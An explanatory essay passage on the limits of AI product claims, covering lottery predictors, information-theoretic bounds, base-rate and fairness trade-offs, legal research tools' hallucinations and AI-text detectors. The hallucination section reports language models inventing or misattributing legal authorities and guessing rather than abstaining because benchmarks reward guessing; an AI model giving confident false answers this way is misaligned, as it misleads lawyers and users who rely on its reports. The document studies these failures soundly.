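Several companies nevertheless sell AI that studies past draws. According to its listing in Apple's app store, IMMOGROUP-FZCO's *LOTTERY AI* examines earlier numbers to "identify those most likely to be drawn in the future". The company admits there that nobody can know the numbers "with certainty", but the app can't beat chance at all. Musabini advertises new predictions for every draw and an increased success rate from *Powerball AI Number Predictor*, which users rated 4.7 stars out of 5.

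SquatchCraft calls its app *PowerPlayAI* the "world's best-proven lottery picker", although it adds that outcomes remain random. The company says its paid model beat random picks in 56.95% of 10,000 trials, with 24,171 extra matching balls over 1.98 million ticket comparisons.

At three draws a week, 1.98 million Powerball draws would take over 12,000 years, so the trials must have reused the same draws many times. Each trial made 198 comparisons. If every trial used the same 198 draws, the model's advantage was about 2.4 balls per trial. A random player would match about 79 balls in 198 draws, with a standard deviation of about 8, so luck could easily explain a lead of 2.4. Repeating the same draws 10,000 times makes the result look solid but adds no evidence.

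All this assumes the lottery is fair. A worn ball or a badly mixed container could leave a pattern for software to find. *Statistical auditing and randomness test of lotto k/N-type games* (2008), an analysis of Mexican and Italian lotteries, notes that nobody can strictly prove that a sequence is random, but statistical tests can check whether past results fit the probabilities of a fair draw.

When a system scores better than the theory allows, that is a reason to look for a mistake in the test. *SmileyNet* (Birk, 2024), a satirical paper, presents a neural network that predicts coin flips from pictures of tea leaves with 72% accuracy. Birk leaves it to students to find the trick, but the setup contains a strong clue. The simulated coin turns over in each round, so heads and tails alternate, and Birk makes each picture by changing a few pixels of the previous one. The pictures can therefore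 carry traces of the round number, which determines the outcome. The test pictures also come from the same series as the training pictures. None of this would help predict real coin tosses, for which 72% accuracy would be better than the theory allows.

### Why processing adds no information

Software can't get more information out of an input than was there, though it often seems to, for example when it sharpens a blurred photograph of a license plate. If "B" and "8" leave exactly the same blur, the software can only guess which was on the plate. It will guess right more often if it has learned from millions of plates that "B" is more common in that position, but that is knowledge about plates in general, and the best rule already uses it.

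Information theory has a general version of this argument. It measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss and a choice among M equally likely answers has log₂ M bits. The mutual information I(V; Y) is the number of bits by which seeing the input Y reduces the uncertainty about the answer V, on average. If a system sees only Y and produces a guess G, then

I(V; G) ≤ I(V; Y).

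*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) explains how this result, the data processing inequality, leads to limits that hold for every algorithm. Processing can still be useful, because information can be present in an image and still be hard for a person to use. For example, a radiologist may spot a tumor only after software has raised the contrast.

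Fano's inequality turns a shortage of information into a minimum error rate. Suppose a system has guessed one of M possible answers and is wrong with probability *e*. To remove the uncertainty that remains, one could first ask whether the guess is right, and then, only if it is wrong, which of the other M − 1 answers is correct. The remaining uncertainty can't be larger than what these two questions settle:

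H(V | G) ≤ H₂(*e*) + *e* log₂(M − 1).

Here H(V | G) is the uncertainty about the answer once the guess is known, and H₂(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. When all answers are equally likely, this leads to a simpler formula:

*e* ≥ 1 − (I(V; Y) + 1) / log₂ M.

Suppose a company offers to identify one person among about a million from nine yes-or-no answers. Nine answers allow only 512 combinations, so the system could never identify more than 512 of the million people. Fano's inequality gives a much weaker limit. Identifying one person in a million takes about 20 bits, and nine answers carry at most 9, so by the inequality the system must be wrong at least half the time. Fano's inequality is more useful when the inputs are noisy and there is no simple way to count the possibilities.

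For a yes-or-no question, the simpler formula gives a negative number, which is useless, so Scarlett and Cevher recommend H₂(*e*) ≥ 1 − I(V; Y) instead (again for equally likely answers). The crack sensor's readings carry about 0.29 bits, which gives an error of at least 20%. The exact Bayes error was 25%, so this minimum is correct, but the true error can be higher.

### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved theorems that seem to rule out much more. According to these "no-free-lunch" theorems, no learning algorithm is better on average than any other, or than guessing.

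*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of someone who gets a bowl of oatmeal every morning and tries to predict whether it will be tasty, using only the record of earlier mornings. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories. Any prediction rule makes no mistakes in one of them, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over all eight, every rule is wrong half the time, including the rule that always bets against the pattern so far.

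The general theorem for yes-or-no classification concerns algorithms that work from the training data alone. It gives every one of them an expected error of exactly 1/2, under three conditions:

- every possible way of labeling the cases is equally likely;
- only cases that were not in the training data count;
- every wrong answer counts as one error, and every right answer as none.

The result depends mostly on the first condition. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for 1,000 years. If all sequences of colors are equally likely, the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that the condition amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and that Wolpert never justified it. A fair lottery satisfies the condition, but most things people want to predict don't.

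A weaker theorem, from a standard textbook that they discuss, does not need this condition. For any algorithm that sees at most half of the possible cases, there is some task on which its expected error is above 25%, although another algorithm would get that task entirely right. This is enough to refute an advertisement for software that "learns anything from any data", since every algorithm must favor some patterns over others and will fail where those patterns are absent.

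The no free lunch theorem doesn't show that any particular product must fail, because a product only has to handle its own task. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real datasets differ greatly from random ones and share a lot of structure. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Random data have no short description, but the labels in real datasets can usually be compressed. When they rearranged tables of data, such as flight delays, into images, networks designed for pictures still learned rules from them that provably carry over to new cases. Language models favored simple number sequences even before training.

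One algorithm can therefore do well on many real tasks. To use a no-free-lunch theorem against a product, a critic would first have to show that the product's task lacks the patterns its algorithm favors, and the critic would then no longer need the theorem.

### Alarms about rare events

When true cases are rare enough, most alarms are wrong, as with polygraphs used to screen for spies. Even a detector that catches 99% of true cases and clears 99% of the others has this problem. If 1 case in 10,000 is true, a million cases include 100 true ones. The detector catches 99 of them but also raises 9,999 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms are right.

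How much better would the detector have to be? Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, answers this with the likelihood ratio, LR, which is the share of true cases that a system flags divided by its false positive rate. An alarm multiplies the odds of a true case by the LR. For a base rate *b* and a desired PPV of *a*, the system needs

LR ≥ [*a* / (1 − *a*)] × [(1 − *b*) / *b*].

The detector's likelihood ratio, which is its true positive rate divided by its false positive rate, is 0.99 / 0.01 = 99. For half of its alarms to be correct, it would need a ratio of 9,999, which means cutting its false positive rate from 1% to about 0.01%.

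Pollanen applies the formula to tools that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested for a violent felony if released before trial. In most places, 2% to 5% of released defendants are. At 3%, a tool needs an LR of about 32 for half of its flags to be right, and published evaluations suggest that current tools reach 2 to 6. Recalibration rescales a tool's scores so that its stated probabilities match what happens, which may stop the tool from reporting a 10% risk as nearly certain. But it can't close the gap in LR, because it keeps people in the same order of risk and the tool can still only flag the same people.

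A developer can use the formula to calculate the likelihood ratio a tool needs, but the formula doesn't prove that no tool could reach it. DNA tests, for example, can have enormous likelihood ratios. Pollanen's conclusion that the available data may not support confident predictions of rare violence therefore also depends on how well existing tools have performed.

The same arithmetic affects newer AI tools. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models as checkers of the references in scientific papers. If 2% of references were bad, only 4% of the references GPT-5.1 flagged would be bad. Some models caught at least 89% of the bad references, but an even smaller share of their flags would be correct because they also flagged so many good references.

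Combining detectors doesn't always help either. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble of several. If 1% of images were AI-generated, about 57% of the single detector's alarms would be right, compared with 13% for the ensemble, whose false positive rate was 9.4 times higher. Adding a second test can help much more if its errors are independent of the first one's, because the likelihood ratios then multiply. In the 1-in-10,000 example, counting only cases flagged by two independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 99, would raise the PPV from 1% to almost 50%.

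Some developers instead require more evidence before the system raises an alarm. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), which models software that flags people for matching a list of attributes, finds that false alarms fall very fast as the required number of matches rises. But the system also misses more real targets, and if the required number is high enough, it flags hardly anyone.

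A product with a PPV of 1% can still be useful if a second check is cheap and harmless, because it can narrow a million cases down to about 10,000 that include 99 of the 100 true ones. It is much harder to defend if each alarm leads to an arrest.

### Fair in every sense at once

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, its maker, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups. Both findings were right, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that they were bound to occur together.

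Let FPR be the false positive rate and FNR the miss rate, meaning the share of true cases that the tool fails to flag. In a group of N people with base rate *b*, the tool correctly flags *b*N(1 − FNR). Since a share PPV of all flags is correct, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for every correct one. Dividing the number of false flags by the (1 − *b*)N people who do not reoffend gives

FPR = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

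If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and the same miss rate, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows two groups that both have a PPV of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
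| False positive rate | 30% | about 13% |

In the Florida data that Chouldechova used, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for tools that give probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group, so that of the people with a score of 0.6, 60% turn out to be true cases in either group.
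- People who are true cases have the same average score in both groups.
- People who are not true cases also have the same average score in both groups.

No human judge or algorithm can meet all three conditions unless the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Let *y* be the average score of the true cases and *x* that of everyone else. In a calibrated group with base rate *b*, the average score is also *b*, so *by* + (1 − *b*)*x* = *b*, which gives *x* = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × (1 − *y*). If two groups have the same *x* and *y* but different base rates, this equation holds for both only when *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which is perfect prediction.

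Neither exception helps a seller much. With equal base rates, a tool could meet all three conditions by giving everybody the same score, but it would be useless. Equal base rates also don't guarantee equal treatment. In Pollanen's simplified model, two groups offend at the same rate, but police watch one more closely. More of that group's innocent members therefore collect recorded "risk factors", and flags for that group are wrong more often.

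Prediction can rarely be perfect, but better prediction reduces the conflict. With a PPV of 0.95 and a miss rate of 0.05, the false positive rates in the example would be 5% and about 2%, instead of 30% and 13%. More training data can narrow the gap this way only until the tool reaches the best accuracy its inputs allow.

Equalizing error rates across groups can make a tool's flags less reliable in one group than in the other. This complicates the usual reply to these theorems, which is that nobody needs every kind of fairness at once and one can choose which measure to equalize. If a tool kept its miss rate of 30% in both groups and also had a false positive rate of 30% in both, it would wrongly flag 210 people in group B instead of 90. A flag would then be right 70% of the time in group A and 50% of the time in group B, so a judge who treated all flags alike would be making a mistake.

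The choice of which measure should come first depends on what happens to the people who get flagged. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives a longer sentence to everyone rated high risk. If the difference is two years, people in group A who would not reoffend spend about four months longer in prison, on average, than such people in group B. If a flag leads to help with housing or treatment instead, a critic might worry more about the people the tool misses. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a way to settle the conflict. A company can truthfully advertise a tool as fair by one stated measure, but it can't promise fairness by all of them when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

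## Can a language model be free of hallucinations?

A language model writes by producing likely words one after another, and it can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one. Researchers call these plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Lawyers have particular reason to worry, because courts have fined people for citing cases that a chatbot invented. Companies that sell legal research software have therefore advertised their tools as free of hallucinations.

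### "Hallucination-free" legal research

LexisNexis, one of the two largest companies in American legal research, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its product Lexis+ AI. Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival service Westlaw, wrote that its tool avoids hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content. Both companies use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The software searches a legal database for relevant documents and passes them to a language model with the user's question, so that the model can consult them when it answers.

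In the spring of 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 legal questions to three of these products (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024). They had registered the questions in advance, so they couldn't pick ones the tools were known to get wrong. Eighty questions were general legal research, 70 depended on a place or a date, 30 asked for simple facts about a case, and 22 contained a false premise. They graded every answer by hand and counted it as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claims. Refusals and answers without proper citations counted as incomplete.

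| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4, which answered without a legal database, hallucinated more often than any of the legal tools, so retrieval helped. But many of the remaining errors were serious. One answer from Westlaw's tool described the Nebraska Supreme Court reversing the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which a state court cannot do.

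Whether the LexisNexis claim is true depends on what "hallucination-free" means. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it offered a real case by a different judge, so the answer was false even though the citation was genuine. They point out that a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question and still meet the narrow version of the claim, which only requires links to lead to real documents. LexisNexis later wrote that its promise was "not perfection", only that the linked citations were free of hallucinations.

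### Newer tests

The 2024 error rates do not describe the products on sale now. According to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?*, LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and West released CoCounsel in August 2025. Thomson Reuters now advertises CoCounsel Legal to small firms with the softer phrase "cite with confidence".

The newer tools have had few independent tests. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) gave 200 American legal research questions to three specialized products, to ChatGPT and to a group of lawyers. All four AI products scored within four points of one another, according to LawSites (2025). Alexi, which makes one of them, reported 80% accuracy for its product and 71% for the lawyers. The comparison with lawyers is useful because they are not advertised as error-free. But Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that all the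 market leaders were missing. At least one major vendor took part but did not want its results published, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025).

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the two market leaders on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the American states. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. Westlaw's tool reported 596 legal provisions that were not in the answer key, while Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions in the key.

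The answer key, which government lawyers had compiled, had gaps. A research tool called STARA, which some of the researchers had helped to develop, scored 83% against the original key and 92% after the researchers corrected the key's apparent errors. They didn't recheck the commercial tools' errors in the same way, so those scores may be somewhat too low. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut the background they gave it.

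*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that a public tracker had listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support, which a check for invented cases would have missed.

None of these results shows that a better tool is impossible. Several theorems do seem to show this, and they rest on quite different assumptions.

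### A world built to contradict the model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a program that turns every input into an output. It represents the truth as another program, *f*, which gives the single correct output for each input. Training can use any finite number of examples of *f*. The model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from that of *f* for at least one input.

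Their proof is a diagonal argument, like the one against a perfect halting checker. They list every model at every stage of training and define *f* so that each entry in the list is wrong on at least one input. To make each entry wrong on infinitely many inputs, they define *f* on the *n*th input to differ from the outputs of the first *n* entries.

The theorem's proof starts with the models and then constructs a truth that contradicts them. Suppose a model outputs "Canberra" when someone asks for the capital of Australia. The proof can use a world where the capital is some other city, which makes that answer a hallucination. So no model can be right in every conceivable world, but a customer only needs a model that is right in the actual world.

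Xu and colleagues argue that the result applies to real products because their formal world is part of the real one, but this does not follow, because nothing guarantees that the *f* they construct has anything to do with questions people ask. Their argument about particular tasks is stronger. For example, no program can correctly answer every question about whether one statement follows from another in first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics. An advertisement for a chatbot that correctly answers *any* question must therefore be false.

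The paper also describes two exceptions. A model can avoid hallucinating by never answering, and the main theorem doesn't apply to a model that gets information about *f* from a source other than its training examples, such as a database, as legal research tools do.

### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) instead bases its argument on missing information. A model can learn a rule for telling which of two numbers is larger, but there is no rule for working out what a particular stranger had for lunch last Tuesday. The model cannot infer an arbitrary fact like this if it is missing from the training data.

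How often will this happen? Suppose the training data contain ten statements about lunches. One of them appears four times, another appears three times, and three appear once each. If you take out one of the ten at random, there is a 3 in 10 chance that the other nine do not contain it. By the same reasoning, about 30% of future statements about lunches will be new. (The estimate goes back to Alan Turing.)

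If the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often statements occur in real text, it must give at least about 30% of its probability to statements that are not in its training data. It cannot separate the true ones from the false ones that are equally plausible, and nearly all of these plausible unseen statements are false, because for each lunch the stranger ate, there are many the stranger could have eaten but didn't. So nearly 30% of the statements the model generates about lunches will be false.

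Ten statements are too few for the actual theorem, which subtracts several corrections. For a model trained on *n* documents, it holds with a probability of at least 99% that

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√*n*.

The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each document contains at most one fact, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Real training data are messier, which would usually make the model's errors worse.

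The corrections can reduce the bound to zero. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term for birthdays is 300/364, or 82%. If fewer than 82% of the birthdays appear only once, the theorem gives no useful bound.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, have a version with a much smaller correction of this kind. It also allows for questions and for the answer "I don't know". Let *s* be the share of *N* training examples that answer a question appearing only once, and let δ measure the miscalibration. For birthdays, the result is

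error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

If 20 million of 100 million training examples about birthdays concern a person who appears only once, *s* is 20%. The two middle terms are about 0.5% and 1.5%. A perfectly calibrated model will therefore give a wrong birthday in at least 18% of its responses to such questions.

These bounds do little to explain invented court cases. Kalai and Vempala observe that references to books and articles tend to appear in many places, so there is no statistical reason a model must make them up. The same should hold for court decisions that other courts cite. They also warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, because developers can train a model further after it has learned to predict text. This reduces hallucinations but makes the model less calibrated.

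### Writing is harder than judging

Kalai and colleagues prove a general theorem that includes birthdays as a special case. It connects the errors a model makes when writing to the errors it would make when judging whether statements are valid.

Suppose there are *E* possible false statements. The researchers imagine a test in which half of the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are false ones picked at random. They use the model to judge each statement, accepting it if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E* and rejecting it otherwise.

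The judge can go wrong by accepting false statements. The model gives each of those a probability above 1/*E*, so if there are many of them, it must also generate falsehoods often. Or the judge can reject valid statements, which means that much of real text consists of statements the model considers unlikely. A calibrated model generates such unlikely statements about as often as they occur in real text. But valid statements can account for only a little of this if false ones vastly outnumber them, so most of what the model generates there is false. Adding up both kinds of mistake gives

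error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − (valid statements / false statements) − δ.

A model's error rate in writing statements is therefore at least about twice its error rate in judging whether statements are true. The theorem holds whatever makes judging hard, and sometimes the cause can be fixed. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word before answering, got it right. But even a better model could not work out a birthday that the data do not contain.

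### Why finished products still guess

The bound applies to base models, which have only learned to predict text. Kalai and colleagues note that anyone could use a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator to build a system that never hallucinates, as long as it outputs "I don't know" for everything else. The system would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text, but that wouldn't matter to customers.

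According to the paper, products still make things up after further training because developers train models to do well on tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests that the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a wild guess could only help a model's score.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how sure it must be to answer and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the required confidence is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and abstaining scores 0. With *t* at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it does better to abstain. This account of the incentives is plausible, but the paper does not test whether a model retrained under the new scoring hallucinates less.

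Demir measured how readily models abstain on a legal task. Each of 5,314 questions showed a passage from a court opinion and asked which of five holdings (legal points decided in a case) the court was citing. Demir replaced the right holding in 1,670 questions with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six chat models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. They were mostly small models on low reasoning settings, and none was a commercial research tool, so stronger systems may do better.

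The most cautious system in the test was Jev, which returns a probability for each option and writes no text. It still picked a wrong holding 30% of the time, and it abstained on 26% of the questions that had a right answer. No chat model abstained on more than 8% of them. Accepting the best chat model's answer only when a second model of Jev's type agreed halved the wrong citations, but someone has to review the cases where the two disagree.

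### Can software detect hallucinations?

If a model cannot avoid errors, a second program might be able to catch them. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies a detector that is given an endless list of true statements and can check what the language model can output. To succeed, the detector must settle, after some finite time, on the right answer about whether the model ever produces a falsehood.

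They proved that such a detector exists for a collection of possible worlds exactly when a learner could identify the true world from the same list. For most collections, neither is possible. To turn a detector into a learner, we can treat each candidate world as a language model and test it for hallucinations. The list of true statements eventually rules out every world that lacks one of them, and the detector rules out the worlds that contain false statements.

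A simple case shows why it is hard to detect when a model outputs too much. Suppose a model can output every whole number, and the true numbers are either all of them or only those up to some unknown limit. An adversary shows the detector examples of true numbers. It repeats the number 1 until the detector reports a hallucination, then adds 2 and waits for another report, then adds 3, and so on. If the reports ever stop, the adversary stops adding numbers, so the true numbers have a limit and the detector has missed the model's hallucinations. If the reports keep coming, the adversary eventually shows every number, so all of them are true and the detector never stops raising false alarms.

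The problem disappears if the list also contains false statements labeled as false. If the limit is 50, the number 51 will eventually appear labeled "false", and the detector only needs to check whether the model can output it. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this works for every collection of worlds that one can list, but they give no limit on how long the detector may take to find the error.

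The negative result does not rule out checking legal citations. A complete database of court decisions shows which cases exist and, by omission, which do not. A lawyer also needs to check only one answer at a time, whereas the detector in the theorem has to judge everything a model could output.

### What "zero hallucinations" could mean

Other papers from 2025 treat hallucination as unavoidable. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the diagonal proof to show an innate limitation, and concludes that developers should aim to reduce and manage hallucinations rather than eliminate them. It recommends outside aids such as RAG. But the proof doesn't cover systems with such aids, so it can't show that they must hallucinate. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) states a condition in its title, the open-world assumption,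 which may not hold for a tool that answers only from a closed set of documents.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) accepts the proof but disputes its importance. A model can be wrong on infinitely many inputs that together almost never come up, such as questions a billion words long.

Much of this disagreement is about whether the system has to answer. A system that must answer every question, including ones about birthdays it has never seen, will get some wrong. None of these theorems rules out an error-free system that may abstain, although it could abstain so often that it is useless. Abstaining often also doesn't guarantee that the remaining answers are reliable. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62% of the Stanford questions, and nearly half of its other answers contained a hallucination.

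Whether zero hallucinations is achievable also depends on what the seller counts as a hallucination. Software can make sure that every citation leads to a real document by looking each one up and deleting those it doesn't find. In a paper they wrote in 2024, Magesh and colleagues mention a report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases from 2025, which a lookup would have caught. Software can also check that every quotation appears word for word in the document cited.

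It is much harder to ensure that each source supports the sentence that cites it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) points out that whether a source supports a claim depends on factors including the jurisdiction, the date, the court and the stage of the proceedings. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must misreport a document it has been given, because anyone who can check the output against the document can filter out the mistakes. But that check requires understanding what the court decided, which the tools of 2024 often failed to do. An error rate of zero has not been proved impossible here, but a seller who claims it needs evidence from tests.

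Nobody can promise a correct answer to every legal question, because some questions are new or unsettled and no document answers them. A seller could still guarantee that citations are real and quotations are exact. For everything else, the seller could publish how often the tool misstates its sources on a fixed set of questions, and how often it declines to answer.

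## Can software tell AI-written text from human writing?

Teachers, editors and scientific journals use software to check whether a person wrote the text they receive. A typical detector sees only the finished text and returns a score or a label such as "human", "AI" or "mixed". A plagiarism checker can show the source that a student copied, but an AI detector has no such evidence, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out.

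A detector can miss AI text or wrongly flag human text, and the second error usually does more harm. Missing a chatbot's essay gives one student an undeserved grade, while a falsely accused student may be punished for cheating and has little evidence to offer except drafts and notes. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reported on writers who say that editors falsely accused them. In 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened one track with a commercial detector and rejected 178 submissions without review, as Nakajima and Mizuno report in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026). That was 18.4% of the track, so the track had about 970 submissions. If people wrote 800 of them, a false positive rate of 1% would mean about eight wrongful rejections, and a rate of 0.02%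 would probably mean none.

### A limit on every detector

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on how well any detector can perform. The limit depends only on the total variation distance (TV), which measures how much the distribution of texts people write differs from the distribution of texts a model writes.

At any threshold, a detector flags some set of texts. TV is the largest possible gap between the share of AI texts and the share of human texts that fall into the same set. So the share of AI texts the detector catches can exceed its false positive rate, the share of human texts it flags, by at most TV.

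The AUC is the area under the curve that plots the share caught against the false positive rate. The highest curve that the limit allows starts at TV, rises in a straight line until it reaches 1, and then stays flat. The area above it is a triangle whose two short sides both have length 1 − TV. Subtracting that triangle from 1 gives

AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

With a TV of 0.5, the AUC can be at most 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. With a TV of 0.1, it can be at most 0.595, which is little better than guessing. Even the best rule may not reach the limit. The crack sensor from earlier, for example, has a TV of 0.5 but an AUC of 0.825.

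If the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text is 0.5, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% can catch at most 51% of AI texts, even though its AUC could be as high as 0.875. Catching 90% at the same false positive rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

The theorem doesn't show that detection is impossible, because it doesn't give the TV. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that better models imitate human writing more closely, which lowers the TV and makes detection harder. They supported this with an artificial language, which larger networks learned more exactly, and with text from four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. To make the GPT-2 calculation manageable, they sorted all words and word pieces into five groups and compared only the order of the groups. By this measure, the larger models came closer to human text. But the grouping discards most of the information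 that could distinguish AI text from human text, and it can lower the TV but not raise it, so the experiment doesn't show how far apart the full texts were.

### More text, more evidence

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied that TV depends on how much text the detector gets. Suppose 55% of a model's sentences have some quirk that only 45% of a person's sentences have. A detector given one sentence can hardly do better than guess, but a detector given many can count how many have the quirk. The table shows the best a detector could do if half of the texts were AI-written and the sentences were independent of one another.

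| Sentences | TV | Best possible accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.10 | 55% |
| 25 | 0.38 | 69% |
| 101 | 0.69 | 84% |
| 401 | 0.96 | 98% |

Chakraborty and colleagues proved that TV approaches 1 as the number of samples grows, unless the two distributions are identical. They estimate that the number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², so halving the TV of a single sentence roughly quadruples the text required. In one of their experiments, a simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two passages from the same source.

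The two theorems don't contradict each other. The AUC bound still holds for long texts, but with the higher TV of long texts.

Software often cannot tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote a single sentence. Both might write "The meeting has moved to Thursday", and no software can find a difference between identical sentences.

An essay contains dozens of sentences, each with many features a detector could use, so the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human essays could be high. But the sentences in an essay share a topic and a style, and Chakraborty and colleagues show that dependent samples help detection less than independent ones do. Finding out how well a detector works therefore requires testing it on real essays.

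A year of a student's essays would give a detector much more evidence than a single essay, provided the student wrote all of them or none. A student who used a chatbot for one essay in ten is a harder case, because pooling the essays doesn't show which ones the chatbot wrote. Pooling suits a social media account that may be a bot, the example Chakraborty and colleagues use.

### Workado's 98%

Workado, whose detector did badly outside academic writing, promised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado also claimed on its website that the detector was trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia. From September 2023 to August 2024, unlimited use cost $49 a month. The software colored each sentence red, orange or green, although single sentences are the hardest to classify. Workado also advertised on its website that the detector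 would "flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic", which is a false positive.

Students in Norway trained the model behind Workado's product for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, with nothing from GPT-4, Claude or Bard. Workado took its 98.3% figure from the students' results on academic text and ran no test on the kind of text its customers submitted.

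The 53% figure for non-academic text also came from the students. The FTC called it an accuracy rate when it announced the case, but the complaint shows it is the share of AI texts the model caught. The students' best accuracy on a mix of human and AI non-academic text was 74.5%. If the mix was half human and half AI, and both figures come from the same test, the model wrongly flagged about 4% of human texts and did better than a coin toss.

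The FTC proposed a settlement with Workado in April 2025 and made it final on August 21. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025). The order bars the company from advertising how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence, and requires it to email its customers about the settlement. The order lasts 20 years, as Goodman and Metrey note in *FTC Issues Final Order Against AI Developer Over False Accuracy Claims* (2025). The FTC objected that Workado had no basis for its accuracy figure, but did not argue that detecting AI text is impossible.

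### Detectors that do well

In the same month, Jabarian and Imas (2025), two researchers at the University of Chicago, published much better results for other products. Their paper, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared the commercial detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai with a free one based on RoBERTa, an older language model that the Norwegian students also used. The texts included reviews, news, blogs, novels and résumés. Pangram made almost no errors of either kind on medium and long texts, according to The Decoder, and the other two commercial detectors wrongly flagged at most 1% of longer human texts. The free detector misclassified up to 78% of human text, according to BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a summary from the university. A buyer who tried only the free detector might have concluded that the task was impossible.

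All three commercial detectors lost accuracy on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. The theory predicts that shorter text is harder to classify.

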